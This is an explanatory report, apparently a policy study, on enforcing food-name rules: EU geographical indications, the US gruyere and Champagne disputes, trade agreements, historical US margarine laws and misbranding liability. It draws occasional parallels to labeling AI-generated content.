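EUIPO's 2016 study gives the best estimate of how well this works. It used the results of official market checks in 17 member states. Inspectors visited shops, restaurants, vending machines, trains and websites, and took nearly 10,000 samples for laboratory analysis, sometimes posing as customers. EUIPO estimated that infringing products were worth €4.3 billion in 2014, or 9 percent of the GI market.

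| Product | Infringement rate | Infringing sales | Premium wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 8.4% | €2,182 million | €1,349 million |
| Spirits | 12.7% | €812 million | €486 million |
| Cheese | 10.6% | €645 million | €235 million |
| Meat | 11.0% | €402 million | €141 million |
| Fruit, vegetables and cereals | 11.5% | €94 million | €23 million |
| Beer | 0.1% | €1 million | Under €1 million |
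| All products, including others | 9.0% | €4,327 million | €2,325 million |

According to the study's summary, inspectors checked about 100,000 products, but its country figures add up to 51,627 products with protected names. The rest may have been ordinary products that inspectors checked for imitation.

That distinction affects the result because the study divided all the irregular products, including imitations, by the number of products that carried a protected name. If an inspector finds 100 products with protected names, five of them false, and four imitations, the infringement rate is 9 percent although only 5 percent of the names are false. In the eight countries that reported enough detail, 42 percent of infringements were imitation or evocation, 38 percent were misleading labels, and 21 percent were products from the right region that broke their own specification. If the same split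 held everywhere, that last group would be about two for every 100 genuine names. This fits the finding by Michaelsen and colleagues that producers seldom depart from their specifications, and that when they do, it is usually by accident.

Inspectors also check more often where they expect violations, which would raise the rate. EUIPO corrected for this between product types by weighting each type by its sales, but it could not correct for inspectors who picked the most suspicious cheeses.

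The national figures vary too much to reflect cheating alone. Greece had an infringement rate of 21.9 percent and Germany 7.5 percent, while six countries reported no infringements. Slovakia had checked 5,000 products and Cyprus 38. Spain's rate was 0.4 percent for wine and 14.4 percent for everything else. Eleven countries supplied no usable data, so the study assumed they matched the average. Some of the eleven checked products only after a complaint, and others ran no systematic market checks, although the 2012 regulation already required them to act on their own initiative.

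Despite these doubts, misuse of protected food names appears to be much less common than missing AI labels. In October 2025, Indicator found that about two-thirds of its AI-generated posts had no correct label. The two figures measure different things, but only very large errors in the food study would close the gap.

The food data are now more than a decade old, and there seems to be no newer comparable estimate. EUIPO published other figures in 2025. RTÉ's *€90m in counterfeit food, drink seized in EU last year* reports that authorities seized 22,000 tonnes of food and about 850,000 liters of drink in 2024, and that counterfeits cost makers of wine and spirits €2.28 billion a year in lost sales. These figures include fake brands and leave out many kinds of GI misuse, so they can't show whether the 9 percent has risen or fallen. The 2025 report also repeated the earlier study's market shares,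 including France's 32 percent of GI sales.

### The auditors' report and the Commission's reply

In 2022 the European Court of Auditors, which examines how well EU policies work, published a special report on intellectual property subtitled "Protection not fully waterproof". One of its criticisms concerned checks on geographical indications. EU law required every member state to carry them out, but the states had different ideas about how often and how thoroughly to do so. The auditors recommended that the European Commission give the states official guidelines.

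The Commission published its guidance in April 2026, four years later. Much of it collects national practices that other countries could copy. Spain, for example, gives its market inspectors photographs of the numbered marks they should expect to see, including those on foreign products. The photographs are inexpensive and help an inspector in Seville recognize a fake Greek cheese.

The document also shows that the European Commission knows little about the checks. Member states report every year, but the standard form requires only numbers, and most countries combine their figures for wine, spirits and food. The Commission asks them to separate the categories and explain the results. It also encourages them to inspect restaurants and caterers, and products that use a protected name for an ingredient. In EUIPO's French data, the infringement rate in restaurants was 15 percent above the average.

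The Commission can audit a member state's controls and sue a state that neglects them, as it sued Denmark. But it does not itself inspect cheese, and it cannot set the number of inspectors. *Strengthening the EU Control System for Geographical Indications*, a presentation by a Commission official (Barathova, 2025), lists differences between national control practices as a continuing challenge. In November 2026 the EU's agriculture commissioner, Christophe Hansen, met producers and authorities to discuss practical problems with the new rules, according to *EU reviews geographical food protections amid calls for stronger market visibility* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

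### False names on online platforms

French inspectors found GI infringements online at twice the average rate, according to the EUIPO study. An online seller can reach buyers in every member state without stocking a shelf that an inspector might check.

The 2024 regulation classifies advertisements and listings that misuse a GI as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. A court or authority with the necessary powers under national law can therefore order a platform to act against a listing, and the platform must report what it did. The Act also protects platforms from liability for users' posts only if they don't know the posts are illegal, or if they remove them promptly once they find out. A detailed notice from a consortium can give a platform that knowledge. Unlike India's rules on AI content, EU law does not require a marketplace to investigate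 every listing.

Producers can do much of the searching for misuse themselves. A seller who misuses the name "Parmigiano Reggiano" has to display it to charge extra, so anyone can search for it online. An AI-made video without a label has no comparable name to search for. Article 50 of the AI Act also does not classify unlabeled deepfakes as illegal content.

Italy and Spain have gone further by signing agreements with large shopping platforms to remove illegal listings quickly. These agreements work best when a platform can tell from the listing that the name is false. Someone still has to inspect the cheese itself when a seller offers real-looking wheels with forged marks.

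Web addresses need different treatment because a platform cannot remove them. The EU's national domain registries must now recognize geographical indications when they settle disputes. In March 2024 the wine producers of Côtes de Provence challenged an IT company's registration of cotesdeprovence.fr, and by September the French registry had ordered the address transferred to them. Spain's registry has found 600 .es addresses that contain protected names and may break the rules. A state can also block an infringing address, but only for users within its borders. EUIPO is due to run a service that alerts producers when someone registers their name as a web address, but it was not yet operating in April 2026.

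The duty to recognize GIs in disputes does not cover new domain endings such as .champagne or .feta, which the international organization ICANN assigns. ICANN is due to assess a new round of applications within months. Marzialetti (2026) reports in *‘.Asiago, .Feta and .Champagne’* that Italy and eleven other member states have raised the issue in Brussels.

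## Gruyère, feta and "California Champagne": the same names outside the European Union

A Wisconsin cheesemaker, Roth Käse, began selling gruyere in 1991. The label is legal in the United States because federal law doesn't tie the word to Switzerland or France and American shoppers mostly understand it as a type of cheese. In the European Union, an inspector could act against the same label without waiting for a complaint. A reserved name is protected abroad only if the law there protects it, which often depends on how people already use the word.

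### How gruyere became a type of cheese in the United States

A name is generic when people understand it as a type of product rather than a sign of where the product comes from. Cheddar is an English village, but hardly anyone expects cheddar to come from there. EU law prevents a registered name from becoming generic, whatever shoppers come to think. In US trademark law, a name's status depends on how people understand it, so producers can lose a name that once meant only products from their region. US courts consider what the word primarily means to the relevant public, which for gruyere is everyone who buys or eats cheese.

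In the United States, producers usually protect a place name with a certification mark, whose owner decides who may use it but doesn't use it itself. The Swiss Gruyère makers' consortium applied for "Le Gruyère" in 2010. The US Patent and Trademark Office refused, because it found that the public saw gruyere as a firm, nutty cheese that anyone could make anywhere. In 2013 it registered a logo with a Swiss cross and the words "Le Gruyère Switzerland". The consortium also wrote to American retailers and manufacturers, asking them to stop using the name for non-Swiss cheese. Some agreed, but many refused.

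In 2015 the Swiss applied again, this time with their French counterparts and for the single word "Gruyere". The U.S. Dairy Export Council (a trade group) and two companies opposed the application. The opponents won before the trademark appeal board, in a federal district court in 2021, and in the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals in March 2023.

In *Interprofession du Gruyere v. U.S. Dairy Export Council*, Chief Judge Gregory (2023) began with the 1977 federal standard for gruyere, which covers holes, flavor, fat, moisture and aging (at least 90 days), but not where the cheese comes from. The consortiums replied that Roquefort has both a federal standard and a certification mark. Gregory pointed out that the Roquefort standard also allows the name "sheep's milk blue-mold cheese", while the gruyere standard has no alternative name.

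It also mattered that the supermarket chain Wegmans sold more Wisconsin gruyere than Swiss gruyere in every year from 2016 to 2021 except 2020. The Wisconsin cheese came from Roth Käse, a dairy that the Swiss company Emmi had since bought. Under an agreement with the consortium, the dairy stopped calling its own brand gruyere in 2013, but it kept supplying retailers that sold the cheese as gruyere under their own labels. The consortium's complaint letters also counted against it, because each one was evidence that another seller was using the word.

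Some of the opponents' evidence was weaker. The district court had concluded from import statistics that most imported gruyere came from the Netherlands and Germany. Those statistics covered a category of processed cheese and showed only 292,035 pounds from Switzerland in 2020, when Swiss producers shipped about seven million pounds of gruyere. Gregory rejected that conclusion and also treated the dictionaries as neutral, because some mentioned Switzerland or France and others didn't. Websites with recipes for "Wisconsin Gruyère" did support the opponents.

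The opponents had no consumer survey, and the court didn't require one. A survey would have been better evidence, because labels and recipes show how sellers and writers use a word, which is only indirect evidence of what shoppers think it means. But the court considered the other evidence so one-sided that it saw no need for a trial. The district court had accepted that "gruyere" might once have meant only Swiss and French cheese, but found that decades of sales of cheese from elsewhere had "eroded the meaning of that term" (quoted by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency). The Swiss can still stop others from using their logo, but not from using the word "gruyere".

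### What TRIPS requires for cheese and for wine

The main worldwide rules are in TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that binds World Trade Organization members. Article 22 covers GIs for all products, Article 23 adds protection for wines and spirits, and Article 24 lists the exceptions.

| Use of a protected name on a product from elsewhere | Cheese and other goods | Wines and spirits |
|---|---|---|
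| The label misleads buyers about the origin | Producers can stop it | Producers can stop it |
| The label states the true origin | Allowed unless it still misleads or is unfair competition | Producers can stop it |
| The label adds "style", "type" or "imitation" | Allowed unless it still misleads or is unfair competition | Producers can stop it |
| The name is the common word for the product in that country | A country may allow it | A country may allow it |
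| The seller used the name in good faith before April 15, 1994, or for ten years before that date | No special exception | A country may let the seller continue |

"Wisconsin Gruyère" is therefore easy to defend under TRIPS, while "California Champagne" needs an exception. The agreement gives no reason for protecting wine more than cheese. The usual explanation is that European governments wanted the stronger rule for all products, countries whose settlers had brought European food names with them resisted, and the two sides could agree on it only for wines and spirits. The United States still officially opposes extending the wine rule to other products, according to the US Trade Representative's *2026 Special 301 Report*.

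For both groups of products, TRIPS requires only that "interested parties" have legal means to stop misuse. A government can comply by letting foreign producers sue in its courts and leaving them to find the offenders and pay the lawyers, as Germany did with Parmesan.

### How "California Champagne" stayed on the label

For decades, US rules treated Champagne as a "semi-generic" name. IP-Watch's *US Congress Passes Legislation on Semi-Generic Wine Names* (2006) explains that American wineries could use it if they printed the real origin next to it, as in "California champagne". The EU objected, and the two sides signed a compromise in March 2006.

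Under the United States and European Community's *Agreement on Trade in Wine*, the US government promised to seek a change in the law that would reserve these names for European wine. In return, the EU would accept wine made by methods that US law allows and simplify its import paperwork. Both concessions took effect only after the US government gave notice that the law had changed, so American exporters had a reason to want the change too. Congress passed the change that December. The restriction covers 16 semi-generic names and Retsina, according to *US-EC Wine Trade Agreement*, a page from TTB, the federal bureau that regulates alcohol labels.

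According to TTB (2006), a winery, or whoever later takes over its business, may keep using a semi-generic name on wine with the same brand name as on a label approved before March 10, 2006. If a winery was selling "Sunny Hill California Champagne" under such a label in 2005, it can still do so today, and so could a buyer of the business, but neither can launch "Moon Valley California Champagne". The clause doesn't limit how many bottles an existing brand can sell.

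This rule is unusually easy to enforce. Wine labels generally need federal approval before sale, so an official only has to compare a new application with the approvals from before the deadline, and doesn't need to taste the wine or prove that a shopper misunderstood the label.

### Danish feta for export

The EU reserved the name "feta" for cheese from Greece in 2002, but Denmark let its dairies keep using it on cheese exported outside the EU. Denmark argued that the EU rules covered only products sold in the EU. The legislative history gave this argument some support. Legalink's *Exports of FETA* (2022) notes that an EU advisory body recommended an explicit rule on exports before the 2012 regulation, but the final text left it out.

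The European Commission sued, with support from Greece and Cyprus. In July 2022 the court ruled that Denmark had to stop the practice, because the regulation covers cheese made in the EU even if it is only for export. The court rejected a second charge that Denmark had broken its general duty to cooperate loyally with the EU, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-159/20* (2022). The case mattered to Greece because feta makes up roughly 10 percent of its food exports, according to DairyReporter's *Greek victory over ‘feta’* (2022).

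The judgment binds dairies in the EU but not their competitors elsewhere. In a country where feta is a generic word, a Danish exporter must now use another name, while an American exporter can sell similar cheese as feta. USTR wrote in 2026 that Denmark and France still export cheese under other European countries' protected names, including feta. It gave no figures, but if the statement is current, some dairies are ignoring the ruling.

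### Cheese names in the trade agreements of 2025 and 2026

The US government has begun to settle the question in other countries by treaty. USTR lists nine Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with terms on common cheese and meat names. Five are with Asian partners (Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Taiwan and Bangladesh) and four are with Latin American ones (Argentina, Guatemala, El Salvador and Ecuador). Ecuador's agreement covers 40 cheese names, according to the Consortium for Common Food Names' *U.S.–Ecuador Agreement Improves Access to Tightly Restricted Dairy Market* (2026).

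The agreement between the United States and Indonesia (2026) is typical. Indonesia may not restrict American products for the "mere use" of a listed name. If it protects another name as a GI for a product whose quality and reputation don't depend on its place of origin, it must let American producers use that name too. The agreement doesn't specify who decides whether a product depends on its place of origin. Either side can respond to a breach under its own law or end the agreement with 30 days' notice, so the United States would enforce the cheese list mainly by threatening tariffs.

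Argentina's list includes some uncontroversial names, such as Brie, Camembert and Gouda, which cheesemakers across the EU may also use because EU law reserves only longer names such as "Brie de Meaux". But it also includes feta, fontina and gorgonzola, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Argentina tells US it will ignore some of EU-Mercosur deal PGI rules*. Argentina is also a party to the EU's agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, which protects 347 European names. It is hard to see how Argentina could keep both promises when American feta arrives. The EU's agriculture commissioner, Christophe Hansen, has said the EU is ready to take legal action if Argentina breaks its commitments, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mercosur, Hansen* reports.

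Mexico faces the same choice. It has signed a treaty with the EU but has not yet ratified it. Morland and Green report that the United States is using trade talks to keep cheese names free to use in Mexico, now a billion-dollar market for American exporters.

A treaty doesn't always settle how a country's authorities will treat a name. China's agreement with the EU leaves "parmesan" free for anyone to use. But according to the Consortium for Common Food Names (2026), which lobbies for users of such names, Chinese courts ruled in January 2025 that a company could not register a trademark containing the word because buyers might confuse it with Parmigiano Reggiano.

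### Ordinary words or taken reputations

The American industry argues that these names are ordinary words and that the EU is using them to shut out competitors. Jaime Castaneda, who heads the Consortium for Common Food Names, calls the EU's approach "a dressed-up trade barrier" in the group's *USTR Report Underlines Landmark Wins for Common Name Protections* (2026). Havarti is probably the industry's best example. Producers in several countries were already making it when an international food standard recognized the name in 2007, but the EU reserved the name anyway in 2019.

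USTR also points out that in 2025 the EU sold the United States more than $1.2 billion of cheese and bought about $19.4 million, a ratio of roughly 60 to 1. The naming rules can explain only part of that gap. Tariffs, health rules and taste matter too, and the naming rules don't stop American producers from exporting cheeses whose names aren't reserved, such as cheddar.

European producers reply that each region built its reputation by following demanding rules, and that outsiders profit from that reputation without following them. Luigi Scordamaglia, president of the farm and food group Eat Europe, warned in a statement published by Agroportal that the protection promised in the Mercosur agreement looks "increasingly fragile". The Gruyère case partly supports the producers' argument. Swiss and French makers use unpasteurized milk from cows that graze on alpine grass, and the American standard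 is much less strict, so two quite different cheeses can carry the same name.

The two sides disagree about what the buyer is paying for. If shoppers take "gruyere" to mean only a cheese that tastes and melts a certain way, reserving the name takes a useful word away from honest sellers, but if they associate it with Alpine dairies, a Wisconsin producer who uses it is trading on those dairies' reputation. American producers' reluctance to change names doesn't settle this, because they would lose sales in either case. It would help to know whether shoppers pay more for Swiss gruyere than for similar Wisconsin gruyere on the same shelf, and whether they would still do so if the labels did not mention the country. The answer may well differ between countries, which is a good reason for courts to look at local usage.

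### What happens to established users

The Swiss consortium first applied for an American mark 33 years after the federal standard for gruyere and 19 years after the Wisconsin dairy began making the cheese. Roquefort's makers registered their American mark in 1953 and still have it. Early registration may not fully explain the difference, but it lets producers object while there are still few imitators. Once more businesses depend on the name, a government that wants to reserve it has to decide what to do about them.

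Australia, which concluded trade talks with the EU in 2026, agreed to protect 396 more European names, according to Allens' *Feta, ouzo, glera* (2026). The rules for existing users vary by name (see the government's summaries: DFAT (2026) for feta and gruyere, and DFAT for the names that Australia will phase out).

| Agreement | Name | Who may keep using it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US wine, 2006 | Champagne | Brands with a label approved before the deadline | No limit |
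| EU–Australia | Parmesan | Anyone | No limit |
| EU–Australia | Feta, gruyere | Producers with at least five years of continuous use in good faith | No limit |
| EU–Australia | Fontina, Munster | Existing users | 5 years |
| EU–Australia | Ouzo | Existing users | 7 years |
| EU–Mercosur | Feta | Existing users in Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay who state the real origin | Up to 7 years |

The Mercosur terms come from an earlier version of the text, *Annex 13-B Geographical Indications as referred to in Article 13.33*, from Argentina's foreign ministry. DFAT says that keeping the name "parmesan" free to use was a top priority for the Australian government. The EU's AI Act also made a concession to existing AI generators, but gave them only four months to start marking their output. Marking new files is mostly an engineering task, whereas a cheesemaker who changes a product's name has to teach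 customers the new one.

A late naming rule can still bind if the government is willing to override businesses already using the name. Danish dairies were already making feta when the EU reserved the name, and they lost the right to use it within the EU. They kept using it on cheese sold elsewhere for another 20 years.

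## Margarine: a label forced on a cheap imitation of butter

American dairy farmers in the late nineteenth century wanted a law making a rival product carry a name that lowered its price, whereas makers of Champagne and Gruyère defend names that raise the price of their own products. Margarine cost less to make than butter and could look just like it, so a shopkeeper earned more by not telling customers what it was. The maker of an AI video has the same reason to leave off a label, which makes the margarine laws the closest historical parallel to AI labeling.

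### How beef fat came to look like butter

Napoleon III of France offered a prize for a cheap, long-lasting butter substitute for the navy and the poor. *The Butter Industry in the United States* (Wiest, 1916) describes the recipe that the chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès worked out in 1867. He heated minced beef with water, potash and sheep's stomachs to free the fat, then pressed the soft oil out of the hard fat. He churned ten pounds of this oil with four pints of milk, three pints of water and a little annatto (a yellow plant dye) to make something very like butter. American makers later added lard, cottonseed oil and, in the best grades, some real butter.

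The dye mattered because shoppers expected butter to be yellow. Butter is naturally deep yellow in spring but paler the rest of the year, so dairies dyed it too. A grocer made this point in his defense in the U.S. Supreme Court case *McCray v. United States* (1904). Undyed margarine was white or faintly yellow. Once both products contained the same dye, a shopper had little besides taste and the seller's word to tell them apart.

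### The 1886 act and the retailer's wrapper

New York and Pennsylvania passed the first margarine laws in 1877. Eastburn Reeder, a member of Pennsylvania's Board of Agriculture, did not mind what price margarine fetched, as long as its makers did not sell it "under our name". By May 1886, 24 states had margarine laws. Seventeen punished the sale of margarine as butter, and seven tried to ban margarine completely. In *State and Federal Legislation and Decisions Relating to Oleomargarine*, a survey for the US Department of Agriculture, Dewees (1939) found that the earliest laws failed because the states lacked adequate staff to enforce them. New York was the first to fix this, by creating the office of dairy commissioner in 1884.

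Congress regulated margarine through taxes. The Oleomargarine Act of August 1886 taxed every pound and charged annual fees to everyone who made or sold it. An amendment in 1902 set different rates for yellow and uncolored margarine.

| Federal charge | From 1886 | Uncolored, from 1902 | Yellow, from 1902 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax per pound | 2 cents | ¼ cent | 10 cents |
| Manufacturer's annual fee | $600 | $600 | $600 |
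| Wholesaler's annual fee | $480 | $200 | $480 |
| Retailer's annual fee | $48 | $6 | $48 |

The act borrowed its stamp system from tobacco. Manufacturers had to mark each package as oleomargarine, the product's legal name, and attach stamps showing they had paid the tax. According to the National Archives' *I Can't Believe It's Not Oleomargarine* (2015), the Commissioner of Internal Revenue, who ran the federal tax bureau, could appoint a chemist and a microscopist to help police the trade. Anyone who knowingly bought unmarked or unstamped margarine for resale risked a $50 fine.

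The Senate Committee on Agriculture and Forestry's *The Oleomargarine Bill* (1901) concluded that wholesalers could tell what they were buying, but that a very large proportion of margarine reached consumers as butter. A retailer could take a pound from a properly marked tub and wrap it in plain paper, and hotels and boarding houses could serve it with no wrapper at all. The label stayed on the tub, much as provenance metadata stays with the original file when someone takes a screenshot.

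Some of the largest manufacturers also promised to protect their retailers if a state prosecuted them. This removed much of the penalty (F in the deterrence condition) for retailers, who were the most likely to be caught.

### Yellow bans and pink laws

Since the label kept getting lost, many states regulated the color. Massachusetts banned margarine that imitated yellow butter in 1891, but allowed the sale of undyed margarine if buyers could tell what it was. Offenders faced a fine of $100 to $500 or up to a year in jail. Milk inspectors had to file a complaint whenever they had reasonable cause, an early form of ex officio control. They could enter shops and take samples, and courts accepted a chemist's sworn certificate as evidence.

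In October 1891 Plumley, the Boston agent of a Chicago manufacturer, sold a ten-pound package of margarine dyed yellow. The package carried every mark and stamp that federal and state law required, but a court still fined him $100. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Plumley v. Massachusetts* (1894). It reasoned that the dye was meant to make margarine "appear to be what it is not", and that an accurate label did not excuse this because unwary shoppers do not study labels.

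New Hampshire went further in 1885 and required margarine to be pink. Vermont, Minnesota, West Virginia and South Dakota passed similar laws. Unlike a label, the color survived rewrapping and would have reached the hotel table, but hardly anyone wanted to eat pink margarine.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Collins v. New Hampshire* (1898) began with another correctly labeled ten-pound package, which an agent of the meatpacker Swift & Co. had sold in Manchester. The margarine was yellow, not pink as the state required. The majority treated the pink rule as effectively a ban, since it forced the seller to make the product unsalable. If a state could demand pink, the majority reasoned, it could also demand blue, or an ingredient with an offensive smell. On the same day, in *Schollenberger v. Pennsylvania*, the Court held that a state could not stop an importer from selling margarine from another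 state in its original package.

Both rulings rested on Congress's power over trade between states, not on free speech, so they don't settle what a modern labeling law may require. They still draw a useful line between forbidding a disguise and ordering a seller to make the product repulsive. Requiring a plain "AI-generated" label is on the permissible side of that line, even if the label puts some viewers off, because it only tells them a fact.

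By 1901, 32 states with four-fifths of the US population had banned yellow margarine. A House committee reported, in a document the Senate committee reprinted, that four-fifths of yellow margarine was being sold illegally. That estimate of illegal sales probably counts sales in states that banned the color, so it doesn't show how many buyers thought they were getting butter.

### The ten-cent tax and how sellers avoided it

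The 1902 amendment was meant to make deception unprofitable. It also ended the protection for original packages, so a state could apply its margarine laws as soon as a shipment arrived.

The tax gap created a new incentive to cheat, because a 50-pound package owed $5 if the margarine was yellow but only 12.5 cents if it was not. In the McCray case, the government sued a grocer for $50 because he had bought a 50-pound package of yellow margarine with stamps for the lower tax. If that were the only penalty, using the wrong stamps would have been profitable unless inspectors caught about one package in ten. McCray argued that the yellow came from dyed butter, which made up more than a third of the recipe. The court ruled that the higher tax applied anyway and refused to examine Congress's motives.

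Manufacturers soon found oils that were naturally yellow. The law taxed "artificial coloration", so they argued that margarine colored with palm oil owed only a quarter of a cent. In 1911 the tax bureau reported almost 2,000 violations and complained that the two rates were nearly unworkable. Congress did not close the loophole until 1931, when it based the tax on the finished color, whatever had caused it.

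Others cheated. *The Margarine Trade* (1915), an article in New Zealand's Stratford Evening Post, summarized a U.S. federal investigation that found more than 200 million pounds of yellow margarine had been sold fraudulently since 1902. Manufacturers had sold about three-quarters of it to dealers as uncolored, and in many cases it reached the public as butter. Butter manufacturers had made the rest and sold it as butter without paying tax. The government had convicted 42 people that year, and 29 of them received prison terms of one month to three and a half years. It also seized several factories.

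At 9.75 cents a pound, the unpaid tax on 200 million pounds was roughly $19.5 million. The fraud averaged about 15 million pounds a year, while manufacturers paid the yellow rate on only about 4 million pounds in 1914, according to figures in Wiest, so most yellow margarine was probably illegal. But the country produced 141 million pounds of margarine that year, so most margarine was now uncolored, and a grocer could not easily pass that off as butter. The tax seems to have stopped much of the deception that the label on the tub had failed to stop.

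The tax didn't destroy the margarine market. Output rose from 21 million pounds in 1887 to 107 million in 1900. It might have grown faster without the tax, but many people evidently bought margarine even when they could see it wasn't butter.

Many buyers dyed margarine in their own kitchens. Lane (2022), in *Stomping the Margarine*, recalls this as extra work that came with the product. Federal rules let makers pack a little dye with white margarine, and a household could color it for its own table without paying the tax. A boarding house that colored it for paying guests legally counted as a manufacturer. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts personal use from its disclosure duty, although a private fake posted online can reach far more people than margarine served at home.

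Distillations, a history of science magazine, reports that smugglers regularly brought yellow margarine into states with color bans during the first half of the twentieth century, and that several went to federal prison.

### Why anyone enforced the rules

Dairy farmers were well organized and had a clear grievance, since every pound of margarine sold as butter could take a sale from them. In 1882 they formed the National Association for the Prevention of Adulteration of Butter, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*. Officers of the National Dairy Union later campaigned for the ten-cent tax, with support from state food commissioners. A label that burdens a product can therefore have determined supporters if the product takes sales from an organized trade. The dairy industry contributed mainly by obtaining laws and inspectors, though outsiders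 could sometimes go to court too. In the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *State v. Makshall*, a margarine seller faced a criminal charge and a separate suit by someone named Slayton for the $50 fine. Half of the fine was for the county, and Slayton presumably stood to receive the rest.

Federal tax officers had a financial reason of their own to look for dye. In 1914 the tax due on 4 million pounds of declared yellow margarine was about $412,000, more than the $342,000 due on 137 million pounds of uncolored margarine. But in 1911 the Commissioner had asked Congress for a flat tax of two cents a pound, which he calculated would have brought in an extra $1.8 million that year. A flat tax would have removed the penalty on yellow margarine that dairy farmers wanted.

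Inspectors could also find and identify margarine. The United States had only 30 margarine factories in 1914, and a laboratory could tell margarine from butter. Shops were much harder to inspect. About 173,000 retailers held licenses to sell uncolored margarine in 1927–28, which helps explain why a label applied at the factory so often disappeared at the counter. Zócalo Public Square's *When the Government Decided the Spread on Your Toast Should Be Pink* cites a 1900 report from Michigan dairymen that inspections under the 1886 act took more time and money than state inspectors had.

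A rule could still have some effect without inspectors. Oklahoma taxed margarine at ten cents a pound from 1931 but never funded the tax stamps, and its tax commission admitted that people generally disregarded the law. Even so, the number of licensed retailers fell from about 3,500 to about 350. Some shops may have kept selling margarine without a license, but others probably stopped to avoid the legal risk.

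### Protection for buyers or for dairies

Supporters of the ten-cent tax openly sought to hurt the margarine industry. Wisconsin's food commissioner told Congress that the aim was to "drive the oleomargarine manufacturers out of the business". William Hoard, president of the National Dairy Union, called the tax "repressive taxation". The minority on the House committee collected statements from chemists that margarine was wholesome, and objected that Congress was being asked to ruin one industry to benefit another.

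Historians mostly agree that dairy interests drove the legislation. Wiest concluded that the main force behind it was "not ethical but economic". Dupré's *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (1999) describes margarine as the first domestic food the US government regulated, and looks to interest groups to explain why American and Canadian rules were so severe. FEE's *The War on Margarine* (2002), a free-market essay, treats consumer protection as little more than a pretext.

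The state taxes of the 1930s are strong evidence for this view, because many applied to white margarine, which deceived nobody. In the nine states that taxed all margarine, the number of licensed retailers fell by 81 percent between 1928 and 1937. In Washington it fell from 3,986 to 11. Minnesota, Nebraska and Wyoming, which raised cattle, taxed margarine that contained too little animal fat. Most cotton-growing states taxed only margarine made with oils such as imported coconut oil, and the number of retailers in that group rose by about 60 percent. The taxes matched what local farmers produced much more closely than they matched any risk to shoppers.

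But the deception was real too. Manufacturers would have had little need to insure grocers against prosecution if the grocers had sold margarine honestly, and the frauds uncovered in 1915 led to prison sentences. Butter manufacturers were also involved, which shows that companies in the injured trade weren't always honest themselves.

The case for the rules weakened as fraud declined. In 1926 Wisconsin's Supreme Court found that nobody had sold margarine as butter in the state for many years. By then some of the false claims came from the dairy industry. In 1925 the Federal Trade Commission acted against a creamery association that had urged shops to drop butter substitutes as "injurious to public health". Rivals have good reason to police a label that burdens a competing product, but also to push for stricter rules than buyers need.

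### What replaced the tax in 1950

President Truman signed the repeal of the federal margarine taxes on March 16, 1950. American Heritage's *Time Machine* calls their history a glaring example of fair-trade regulation "degenerating into simple protectionism". State restrictions lasted longer, and Wisconsin was the last to repeal its own, in 1967.

Congress replaced the taxes on yellow margarine with labeling requirements under general food law. Shops could sell yellow margarine only in packages of one pound or less, with "margarine" or "oleomargarine" in letters at least as large as any others on the label. Each piece inside also needed a wrapper with the name on it. The House minority had proposed something similar half a century earlier, with small factory-made packages and the word "oleomargarine" pressed into every block, so that grocers would not be cutting margarine from a tub.

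The 1950 law also required restaurants that served yellow margarine to say so on a sign or the menu, and to either label each serving or cut it into a triangle.

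## Misbranding and "milk" in US food law: strict liability that is not always used

Under the general food law that took over the regulation of margarine in 1950, a jury can convict a company president who never knew that a label was false. The same law defines milk as something that comes from a cow. Yet the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, lets American shops sell almond and oat drinks as "milk".

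### Misbranding, seizure and standards of identity

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 made it a crime to ship adulterated or misbranded food and drugs between states. Adulterated food is dirty, harmful or bulked out with something cheaper, and misbranded food has a false or misleading label. The government could prosecute the shipper or ask a federal court to seize the goods. A seizure case is formally against the goods, so prosecutors don't have to find out who wrote the false label. The owner loses the whole shipment, which can cost more than a fine.

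The act set no standards for what jam or canned tomatoes had to contain, and it let makers sell mixtures under a "distinctive name" of their own. In the 1930s shoppers could buy Bred-Spread, which looked like strawberry jam but contained no strawberries. Its label didn't use the word "jam," so the government could do little about it.

Congress replaced the law with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which raised the penalties and introduced standards of identity. These fix what a food must contain to use a particular name. *Out with the Old* (Gartner, Klock and Reynolds, 2025) dates the first ones to 1939, for canned tomatoes. A food that "purports to be" a standardized food but doesn't meet the standard is misbranded, even if nobody meant to deceive. The FDA's *Labeling of Plant-Based Milk Alternatives and Voluntary Nutrient Statements* discusses the standard for milk, which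 describes it as what healthy cows give when milked and requires whole milk to contain at least 3.25 percent fat.

A standard makes a name much easier to police because a chemist can quickly measure fat or moisture. Without one, lawyers could argue for months about what shoppers expect from the word "parmesan". Prosecutors in the Pennsylvania cheese case could point to such a standard.

### Guilty without knowing: Dotterweich and Park

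In October 1939 the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, a drug wholesaler in New York State, filled a mail order from an out-of-state doctor for a bottle of cascara compound, a laxative. In January 1940 it filled another for digitalis tablets, a heart medicine. The company had bought both drugs from a manufacturer and repackaged them. The government charged that both were misbranded and that the digitalis was also adulterated. Dotterweich, the company's president and general manager, had no personal connection with either shipment, according to the appeal ruling in *United States v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co*, in the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's case database.

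The jury couldn't agree on whether the company was guilty, but it convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. The judge fined him $500 on each and suspended payment of two of the fines (UNODC's *USA v. Dotterweich*). An appeals court then overturned the conviction because it thought Congress had meant to punish only the company.

The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) restored Dotterweich's conviction. The majority reasoned that a company can act only through people, so everyone with a "responsible share" in an illegal shipment is guilty, whether or not they knew it was illegal. The majority accepted that this could be hard on innocent managers, but reasoned that managers can at least find out what they are shipping, while their customers have no way to check.

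The majority also worried about fines that fall only on companies. A House committee had reported that some manufacturers regarded the old penalties as "a license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". If a false label earns a company $100,000 and the fine is $10,000, the company still profits even if inspectors catch it every time. A manager who is personally convicted can't as easily treat the penalty as a business cost.

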